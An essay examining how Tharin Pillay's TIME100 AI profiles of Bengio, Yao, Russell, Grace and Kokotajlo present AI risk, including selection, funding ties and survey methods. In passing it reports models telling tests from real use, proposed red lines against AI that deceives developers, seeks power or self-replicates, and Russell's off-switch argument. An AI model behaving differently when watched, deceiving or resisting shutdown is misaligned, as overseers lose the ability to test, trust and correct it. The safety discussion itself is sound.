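# Tharin Pillay's TIME100 AI profiles and how they present AI risk

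## How the TIME100 AI list is made and which profiles Pillay wrote

The TIME100 AI is TIME magazine's yearly list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first list in September 2023 and the fourth in August 2026. Each entry has a profile, either a short article or an edited interview, and a few entries cover two or three colleagues together. Tharin Pillay, an editorial fellow at TIME, wrote profiles for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 lists. Pillay's subjects include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the researcher Katja Grace, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis.

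The work of all five people relates to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A central part of AI safety is alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), the safety researcher describes this as "making the machines do what we want". Extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes society-wide harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Arguments about it often focus on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI system that OpenAI describes as "generally smarter than humans". Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

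The claims in a profile are usually the subject's rather than the reporter's, and editors led the group decision about whom to profile.

### How TIME picks the names

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, explains the selection each year in a letter to readers. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) wrote that TIME spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources for the first list. Its editors and reporters cut the hundreds of nominations to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, wanted the list to include industry leaders, outsiders working on the ethical questions, and people using AI to address social problems.

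The method has changed little since. According to the 2024 letter, editors and correspondents also consulted people from the previous year's list (TIME, 2024). In a press release for the third list, TIME (2025) again described months of research, with recommendations from industry leaders and dozens of experts. Ayesha Javed, who had led the 2024 selection with Emma Barker, oversaw the 2025 list. She also oversaw the 2026 list, according to The State of AI (2026), a commentary site. Jacobs's letters for the first three years contain no scoring rule or definition of influence.

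*The State of AI* objects that a process that starts by asking established people for names will partly measure whom people in the field want recognized. That seems right, and it applies to safety researchers as much as to chief executives.

The list also turns over quickly. Ninety-one of the people on the 2024 list were new, and in the 2025 letter, TIME (2025) counted only 16 who had appeared before. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) promised "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". So the list works more like a yearly intake than a ranking. Some critics overlook this. In *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list*, Tom's Hardware (2026) complained that the heads of Nvidia and AMD lost out to Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck. Huang had been on all three earlier lists, and a preference for new names may help explain his omission, but it can't be the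 whole explanation, since Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman came back in 2026.

TIME sorts the names into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers, according to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). Leaders mostly run companies. Innovators tend to have built or made something, and include artists and filmmakers as well as startup founders. Shapers include officials, activists and investors, while thinkers are mainly researchers and writers. The boundaries between the categories are loose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was listed as a leader in 2023, a shaper in 2024 and a leader again in 2025.

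Extreme risk was part of the project from the start, and TIME's editors wanted people who warn about AI on the list before Pillay's first confirmed profile. Jacobs traced the first list to TIME's coverage earlier in 2023, which included an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, and a May issue with a cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. In 2024 Jacobs wrote that safety concerns "animate many of the individuals" on the list. The 2025 letter named Bengio and Pope Leo XIV among a growing number of people warning about AI.

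### Who writes what

The 2024 list had 13 reporters, two project editors, four other editors and three researchers. The 2025 list had 11 reporters and the 2026 list had 17, both with Javed as lead editor. Some editors also write profiles.

Bylines loosely follow the reporters' beats. Charlie Campbell writes about many of the Chinese executives, and Billy Perrigo profiled the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2024. Different reporters sometimes profile the same person in different years. Perrigo profiled Hassabis in 2023 and Pillay did so in 2024. Pillay profiled C.C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC, in 2024, and Campbell did so in 2025.

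Tharin Pillay is interested in how AI and other digital technologies "are changing us", according to the biography on TIME's author page. Pillay's other articles from 2026 fit this interest, covering whether AI systems have minds, why chatbots develop personalities, and what happens to people who hand their thinking over to AI.

The table below includes only the profiles that carry Pillay's name, so its totals are minimums. Pillay has no confirmed byline on the first list, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023*.

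| Year | Category | Profiles by Pillay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | None confirmed | – |
| 2024 | Leaders | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), C.C. Wei (TSMC) | At least 11 |
| | Innovators | Zack Dvey-Aharon (AEYE Health), Piotr Dabkowski (ElevenLabs), Palmer Luckey (Anduril Industries) | |
| | Thinkers | Albert Gu (Carnegie Mellon, Cartesia), Andrej Karpathy (Eureka Labs), Andrew Yao (Tsinghua University), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Katja Grace (AI Impacts), Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly OpenAI) | |
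| 2025 | Leaders | Strive Masiyiwa (Cassava Technologies), David Holz (Midjourney), Amnon Shashua (Mobileye) | At least 9 |
| | Innovators | Refik Anadol (artist), Mati Staniszewski (ElevenLabs), Edwin Chen (Surge AI), Priya Donti (MIT), Mitesh Khapra (IIT Madras) | |
| | Shapers | Stuart Russell (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) | |
| 2026 | Innovators | Anima Anandkumar (Caltech), Brendan Foody (Mercor), Mikey Shulman (Suno), Winston Weinberg (Harvey) | At least 4 |

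Pillay wrote at least 24 profiles over three years, mostly of company founders, executives or technical researchers rather than people who work on AI safety. Most of the safety profiles are from 2024. They cover Bengio, Grace and Kokotajlo, as well as Yao, who had called for an international body to regulate AI. Russell's profile followed in 2025. All four confirmed 2026 subjects are innovators, and three run startups.

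Pillay also had only a part of TIME's safety coverage in 2024. According to the bylines on TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024), Perrigo had the larger share:

- Amanda Askell and Chris Olah, both of Anthropic
- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board
- Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the startup Safe Superintelligence
- Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models

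Harry Booth wrote about Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and now helps lead alignment work at Anthropic. Pillay wrote only some of the profiles, so anyone who wants to know how TIME presented AI risk in 2024 would have to read all three reporters.

### The two formats

The short articles are roughly 300 to 350 words long. Perrigo's piece on Irving and Booth's on Leike are typical, at four paragraphs each. A photo-illustration and the subject's name appear above the text. The article then summarizes the subject's career, picks out one or two claims about AI, quotes from an interview with TIME, and ends by looking to the future. Perrigo opens with good news and bad news. Irving thinks alignment is solvable, but progress is slow enough that people might build very powerful systems before they can control them. TIME's *Jan Leike* opens with Leike's departure from OpenAI and the accusation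 that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman's reply follows in parentheses, and the article ends with a hopeful comment from Leike.

The profiles are too short for much argument. Perrigo reports that Irving considers alignment solvable but gives none of Irving's reasons. Booth reports Leike's view that the past year brought "a lot of good progress" on scalable oversight (techniques that help people give useful feedback to AI models on complex tasks), but cites no result.

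It can also be unclear whether a claim is the subject's or the reporter's. Booth attributes a forecast to Leike with the phrase "what he sees as an impending transformation", but Perrigo follows Irving's good and bad news with "Irving would know", which vouches for Irving. Readers have to watch for such phrases to tell whether a prediction about AI comes from the expert or from the magazine.

In an edited interview, TIME prints the reporter's questions and the subject's answers, so there is little doubt about who holds which opinion. But the reporter has fewer chances to add context or a second opinion between answers, and readers don't see what was cut. Alongside the 2025 list, TIME ran longer profiles of and interviews with four people, including Russell, the actor Natasha Lyonne and Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI.

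### Owners, partners and funders

TIME has business ties to several of the companies it covers. Marc and Lynne Benioff own the magazine, and Marc is also chief executive of Salesforce. In the 2023 letter, Jacobs acknowledged that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies, and wrote that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant". For example, TIME disclosed in a note under the Leike profile that Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, Leike's employer.

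A Salesforce executive appeared on each of the first three lists: Clara Shih in 2023, Silvio Savarese in 2024 and Adam Evans in 2025. Reporters other than Pillay wrote all three profiles. Salesforce is a large seller of AI products, so this doesn't prove favoritism, but readers should know about the overlap.

The note under the Leike profile also covers OpenAI, which has access to TIME's archives under a licensing and technology agreement. In the 2025 letter, Jacobs credited partnerships with companies like OpenAI with helping to make TIME one of the most cited sources on platforms such as ChatGPT. He also announced audio briefings made with Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, was on that year's list as a leader of Meta's superintelligence lab. Among Pillay's profiles, the OpenAI agreement matters most for the one of Kokotajlo, because he had resigned from OpenAI.

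TIME also holds sponsored events around the list. It named PepsiCo, Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm as partners for a dinner tied to the 2025 list, and *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (TIME, 2025) includes the chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm. Deloitte was the main sponsor in 2026, with Booking.com and Cognizant as partners. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors influence who gets named. It objects only that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry together, and that the list "is what fills the room". The people on the list can also use it for publicity. Climate Change AI (2025), a group that promotes AI for climate work, put out a press release when its co-founder Priya Donti, one of Pillay's subjects, was named.

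Pillay and Booth both joined TIME through the Tarbell Fellowship, which places early-career journalists who cover AI in newsrooms and helps to pay for them. TIME disclosed this in its 2024 credits, in a note marked by an asterisk beside each of their names. It said that the fellowship's primary funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and that TIME "maintains editorial independence" from both the fellowship and its funder. Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of AI safety research. The worry is that a funder with strong views on AI risk was helping to pay for reporters who write about it.

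Perrigo, whose name has no asterisk, wrote more of the 2024 safety profiles than the two fellows did, and TIME was writing about extinction risk before the list existed. Money from Tarbell therefore cannot explain why the list covers the subject. The bylines can't show whether the money affects which questions a fellow thinks to ask.

Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna, was also on the 2024 list. Her profile is signed "TIME Staff", as were the 2023 profiles of the computer scientist Andrew Ng and of Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the video company Runway.

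The project credits for 2025 and those in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) have no Tarbell note. However, the biography on Pillay's author page ends by describing Pillay as "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship". It does not mention Open Philanthropy. The page lists articles as late as June 2026, so the support probably continued into that year, unless TIME left an old biography in place.

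## Three senior scientists on AI risk: Bengio, Yao and Russell

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell wrote a paper with 22 others on extreme risks from AI, which the journal Science published in May 2024. They argued that companies may build systems people cannot control, that safety research is lagging, and that governments need to step in. TIME's interview with Bengio is almost entirely about these risks, while its profile of Yao mentions them only in the last sentence. Russell was on the TIME100 AI list in 2023 and 2025.

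### How TIME introduces Bengio

For *Yoshua Bengio*, Pillay (2024) put six questions in mid-July 2024 to the University of Montreal professor, who founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The introduction describes Bengio as one of the most-cited researchers in AI and as "a sober voice on extreme risks". His citations are a matter of record, but "sober" is the magazine's own judgment, since the introduction attributes it to nobody. Some of Bengio's peers would dispute it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, dismisses the idea that AI will take over the world.

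In the interview, Pillay takes the danger as given and asks Bengio what people should do about it. The interview includes no skeptics and no questions about how likely Bengio thinks a catastrophe is, or why.

The introduction accurately quotes the Science paper's list of extreme risks: large-scale social harms, malicious uses and a permanent loss of human control over autonomous systems. But it credits the list to "his research", which makes it sound like one scientist's finding. The paper is a policy article that argues for a plan and reports no experiment. Bengio wrote it with 24 co-authors, including Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

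The account of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI is more accurate. Bengio became the report's chair in November 2023. It brought together 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The introduction leaves out how much those experts disagreed, especially about how fast AI will advance and how plausible a loss of control is. It also doesn't mention that the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio makes many in the interview, and a reader could easily assume that the 75 experts endorse them.

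The first full edition followed in January 2025, as the International AI Safety Report, and the second in February 2026. Bengio chaired both. The 2025 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and privacy. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes pre-release safety tests harder to trust.

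### Why people held back from other technologies

Pillay first asked Bengio what it had been like to move from "pure science" into policy advocacy. Bengio replied that he still does science, but now works mostly on how to design AI systems that behave well even if they become smarter than people. He also spends a lot of time working on regulation, giving talks, and dealing with the media and governments.

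Bengio had cited geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a technology people chose not to use because it was uncertain and possibly harmful. Pillay mentioned that others say the same of human cloning. Bengio added bioweapons, which countries avoid because a pathogen could mutate and spread to their own people. Pillay then asked why people weren't showing the same restraint with AI. "I wish I knew," Bengio said. His psychological explanation was that people are good at holding inconsistent beliefs when this helps them reach their goals, save face, fit in or compete.

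The comparison is weaker than the exchange suggests. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret program to develop them, so the ban only partly worked. Geo-engineering, human cloning and bioweapons also never had a large market, whereas AI companies earn billions of dollars from their products. A company or country that stops alone gives its rivals an advantage. These incentives explain much of why AI development continues without any appeal to cognitive dissonance, although Bengio does mention competition in passing.

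His bioweapons example may be more useful than his point about psychology. If countries hold back on bioweapons because the weapons could hurt them too, then AI developers will hold back when they believe AI could hurt them too. Many developers don't believe this, or don't believe it strongly enough to stop.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Pillay's fourth question was why there is so much tension between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Pillay described the ethics community as worried about disinformation, bias, copyright and jobs, and the safety community as worried about threats to human existence.

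In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

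Bengio told Pillay that the two groups should be allies because both want decisions about AI to take protecting the public into account, which requires giving governments or the international community a say. He compared dealing with present and extreme risks to adapting to climate change and preventing it. People have to do both, he said, though one task is shorter-term and the other longer-term. He added that he had worked on the human rights side for much longer than he had talked about existential risk.

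He explains the hostility by saying that someone who has fought for a cause for years may feel "we should be talking about my thing" when a newcomer raises another. That is probably true of some people, but it reduces the dispute to hurt feelings and leaves out the critics' argument that talk of superhuman AI makes the companies' products look more powerful than they are and draws attention away from what the companies do today.

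Pillay asked Bengio whether governments, with their limited attention, would neglect one set of problems for the other. Bengio thought the opposite was happening. He cited the EU's AI Act and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he said "clearly cover all the risks", and he didn't expect to see a political solution that left any out.

"All" is too strong, since the AI Act exempts military and national security uses. Politicians also sometimes take up one kind of risk without the other. SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature, dealt only with catastrophic harms such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and Bengio publicly supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed more than a dozen others that month on deepfakes and other present problems. But attention to extreme risk hardly crowded out present problems in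 California, and that part of Bengio's claim matters most to the critics.

Donald Trump revoked the whole executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but the AI Act is still law. The order had combined reporting rules for the most powerful models with instructions to federal agencies on discrimination, privacy and workers. Its revocation fits Bengio's view that the two causes succeed or fail together, though he had hoped they would succeed.

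The other half of Bengio's argument is about democracy. "If we lose democracy, we're cooked!" he said. He argued that dictators, such as Vladimir Putin, are surrounded by yes-men, so nobody tells them honestly what could go wrong. A leader who hears no bad news could make a catastrophic mistake with a technology that could endanger everyone. Even people who worry only about extreme risks such as extinction therefore have a selfish reason to defend human rights and democratic institutions.

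This is a good argument for an alliance, but it doesn't settle which policies the allies should support. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) lets outside researchers look for bias and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Restricting the most powerful models to a few guarded labs makes the safeguards harder to remove, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to look for bias and concentrates the power that Gebru and her colleagues complained about. Public control over AI is a way of making such choices, and people who support it can still disagree about what to choose.

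Bengio has suggested elsewhere that several publicly accountable labs in different democracies could work on the most powerful systems, so that no single company or government would control them. This would make power less concentrated, if governments could be persuaded to pay for the labs.

### Is it wrong to make frontier models more capable?

Pillay's last question was whether it is unethical to work on advancing capabilities at a frontier lab. The TIME100 AI list also included Demis Hassabis, who runs such a lab.

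Bengio called it "a tricky question." He reasoned that some safety work consists only of thinking about what can go wrong and how to prevent it, but that putting the solutions into practice takes advances in machine learning, because an AI system has to be very capable to understand what people want and what its actions will lead to. In his view, such competence is necessary for safety but does not guarantee it. He therefore considered capability work acceptable if safety work keeps pace, which he thought was not happening at the leading companies.

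It seems to follow that people doing capability work at those companies in 2024 were acting wrongly. Bengio didn't say this, and the printed interview ends there. He also didn't say what keeping pace would mean. The Science paper is more specific. It calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

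A company can meet Bengio's condition just by labelling more of its work as safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, so a lab could count it as either safety work or product development. A budget share is easier to check than a promise, but someone outside the company would still have to decide what counts as safety.

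A capable system could also identify exactly what its users want and still pursue a different goal. Bengio grants this when he calls competence necessary but not sufficient, and he tries to address it in his later work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million in initial funding. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One use would be to estimate, before an AI agent acts, the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high.

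LawZero is betting that developers can build AI that understands the world without a drive to act in it. The obvious objection is that a good enough predictor is already close to being an agent, because someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answer. Companies are also making their money from agents. Bengio doesn't claim that a technical design can solve this alone, which is one reason he keeps talking to governments.

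### Andrew Yao

Yao is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) is fewer than 200 words long and doesn't quote him. Most of it is about his influence on Chinese AI. His students founded companies such as Megvii and Pony.ai, and he has set up four AI institutes since 2018. In 2024, he became head of Tsinghua's new College of AI, and President Xi Jinping praised him.

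Only the last sentence of Yao's profile is about risk. According to TIME, Yao has become a leading voice on AI safety and has warned about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks autonomously or help create weapons of mass destruction. The profile doesn't explain his reasons or what he thinks anyone should do.

The second omission is odd because the magazine's editors knew that Yao had called for an international regulator in the fall of 2023. In the letter introducing the list, TIME (2024) cited his call as an example of the range of views on the issue. News coverage repeated the point, including *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures* (Wu, 2024), but the profile doesn't mention it.

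Yao's profile also doesn't mention that he works with Bengio and Russell on AI risk. In March 2024 all three signed a statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, which proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These covered cyberattacks, help with weapons, and systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their developers. Yao has Xi's approval and wants international limits, which is at least some evidence against the argument, often made by opponents of regulation in the United States, that China would never slow down. The profile doesn't show, though, whether Yao's standing gives him any say over Chinese policy on AI safety.

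The profile also describes Megvii only as a "software company". Megvii is known for facial recognition, and in October 2019 the US government restricted exports to it, accusing it of taking part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii rejected the accusation. The ethics side of the dispute worries about present harms of this kind, while the short profile that mentions Megvii includes a warning about catastrophic risks from future systems.

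### Stuart Russell

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In January 2025 he won a $25,000 prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The announcement, AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), credits him with leadership in creating the field of AI safety and with the theoretical foundations of "provably beneficial AI".

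The theory starts from a complaint about how researchers usually define success in AI. They give a machine a fixed goal and reward the machine for achieving it. If the goal leaves out something people care about, a capable enough machine will sacrifice that thing. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior.

Uncertainty about whether an action is good gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the machine's user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it proposes the action first and lets the user switch it off, the user will stop the action if it is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain the action was good would not have this reason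 to leave the switch alone. The advantage also depends on the user being able to tell good actions from bad ones, and it shrinks as the user makes more mistakes.

Developers don't build today's models this way. In a May interview with CNN (2023), Russell compared a large language model to a circuit with about a trillion adjustable links, as many as in a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles. He said developers adjust the links until the circuit is good at predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, "and then you hope for the best". He likened training from human feedback to saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" The comparison is a bit unfair to the engineers, but it shows how far these models are from machines with provable properties.

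Even so, TIME's 2023 profile reported that Russell "feels more optimistic than he did a decade ago", in a passage reprinted in *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) by CHAI, his research center at Berkeley. He was more hopeful because warnings from leading scientists, including the pause letter, had made governments willing to listen about safety. He told the World Economic Forum, in remarks published by Sharma (2025), that the letter asked for a pause on more powerful models so that slow-moving governments could catch up, and that some people mistakenly believed it banned AI research.

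That optimism depended on governments acting, and by 2025 that looked less likely. In January, the month Trump revoked Biden's order, Russell wrote in Newsweek that the race to build AGI was "a race towards the edge of a cliff". In 2023 he had asked for a six-month pause, but later in 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

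CHAI recorded Russell among the thinkers on TIME's 2023 list. In 2025 TIME listed him among the shapers, as a co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and didn't mention Berkeley.

The association is a nonprofit based in Paris, founded in 2024, with Russell as president. Its name refers to both sides of the ethics dispute, and its first conference, in February 2025, included people from both. Bengio and Hinton took part, as did Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter. This gives some support to Bengio's view that the two groups can work together, although appearing at the same conference is easier than agreeing on a law. The conference closed with a ten-point call to action that included binding safety standards and more public money for research. Days later, at the AI Action Summit in the same city, the United States and the United Kingdom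 declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

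## A survey of AI researchers and a resignation from OpenAI: Grace and Kokotajlo

Bengio and Russell are two of the best-known people in AI, so their warnings are poor evidence of what ordinary researchers think. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research organization AI Impacts, has surveyed those researchers four times since 2016, and Pillay profiled her for the 2024 list. Pillay also profiled Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring. He had co-written a 2021 AI Impacts study with Grace, and she thanks him in her survey paper, but Pillay doesn't mention their connection in either profile.

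### What Grace asked

TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024) is about an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, then the largest ever. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the results in January as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version under the same title in October 2025.

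One part of the survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, if the lab chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks and, for each one, gave three years with a probability for each year. The team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date for a task is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which was within ten years for all but six tasks.

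In another part of the survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of 11 worrying scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The two examples that TIME quotes are authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and AI worsening inequality (71%). A powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe came seventh by share of "extreme" answers. Most of the worries ranked above it are usually associated with the ethics community.

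Almost everyone also answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the second question. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and also 5% for the chance that this happens within 100 years. But the median was 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI causes such an outcome. Taken together, these answers are incoherent, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each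 version, and perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

### Two mistakes in the Grace profile

Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now. Seventy percent wanted more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, while three in ten wanted the same amount or less. The paper's phrase "broad agreement" is fair, but TIME is wrong to say that researchers' views vary widely but "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

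The survey included Russell's argument about the danger of giving machines badly specified goals. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

The second mistake is about dates. TIME reports that researchers saw a 10% chance of machines beating people at nearly all tasks by 2027, and that this date was "a decade earlier" than the one in the 2022 survey. The 10% date actually moved by two years. The large shift was in the 50% date:

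| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2029 | 2027 | 2 |
| 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 |
| 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 | 48 |

The mistake makes researchers' views of the near future look much less stable than they were. It may come from mixing up two questions, since the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of full automation of all occupations by 2037, a decade after 2027. TIME last modified the page in April 2026 and has corrected neither statement.

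The profile is right that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but it leaves out some of the more reassuring answers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Who answered, and how much the wording mattered

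Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey months before the profile came out, and TIME mentions none of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required him to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

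Only 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took the survey, so worried researchers could have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can change survey results a lot. The 2026 paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar extinction question, compared with 16.2% among Grace's respondents.

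In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. A high turnout of committed safety advocates is unlikely to explain that number.

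Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, suspected that junior people were more likely to respond, and she was right. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations participated at 69% of the average rate. But seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and Grace doesn't answer that objection in the FAQ.

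The effect of wording is a bigger problem. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when the team named a probability and asked for a year, but within 34 years when it named years and asked for probabilities. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 70 years to the forecast, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

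An earlier study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace answers that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That's a good reason to think respondents meant what they said, but it doesn't show that they are good forecasters. She accepts this, and calls the numbers rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis.

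Critics also pointed out that Open Philanthropy helped fund both the survey and the fellowship that supported Pillay. The profile doesn't mention the survey's funders. Grace says that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, so she has little reason to please anyone.

### How the forecasts have held up

The respondents were far too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of manuscripts on AI progress in mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts were still badly split, with a quarter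 putting the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% and another quarter putting it at only 30%.

Several computing milestones have also arrived. Respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, and coding agents can now do both. Automated systems found and patched software flaws in a US government competition in 2025. Progress on physical work has been slower. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and electricians still do that work.

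AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". Other surveys suggest researchers have become more worried. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

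Some prominent researchers give much higher estimates than Grace's median. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Geoffrey Irving, who thought alignment was solvable according to TIME's 2024 reporting, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Grace told Pillay that the "loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" give quite a different picture from the field as a whole. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates fit her point, though her published figures are now three years old.

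### Kokotajlo's resignation

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) reports that he turned down a non-disparagement clause that "would have cost him" about $2 million in equity. He put the equity at risk by refusing the clause, so the wording is confusing. The New York Times put the figure at about $1.7 million.

The profile doesn't explain what happened next. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that included such terms and had Altman's signature on them.

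Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. His decision was no less brave, since he couldn't have known OpenAI would back down, but the profile was published four months later and should have included how the dispute ended.

### The right to warn

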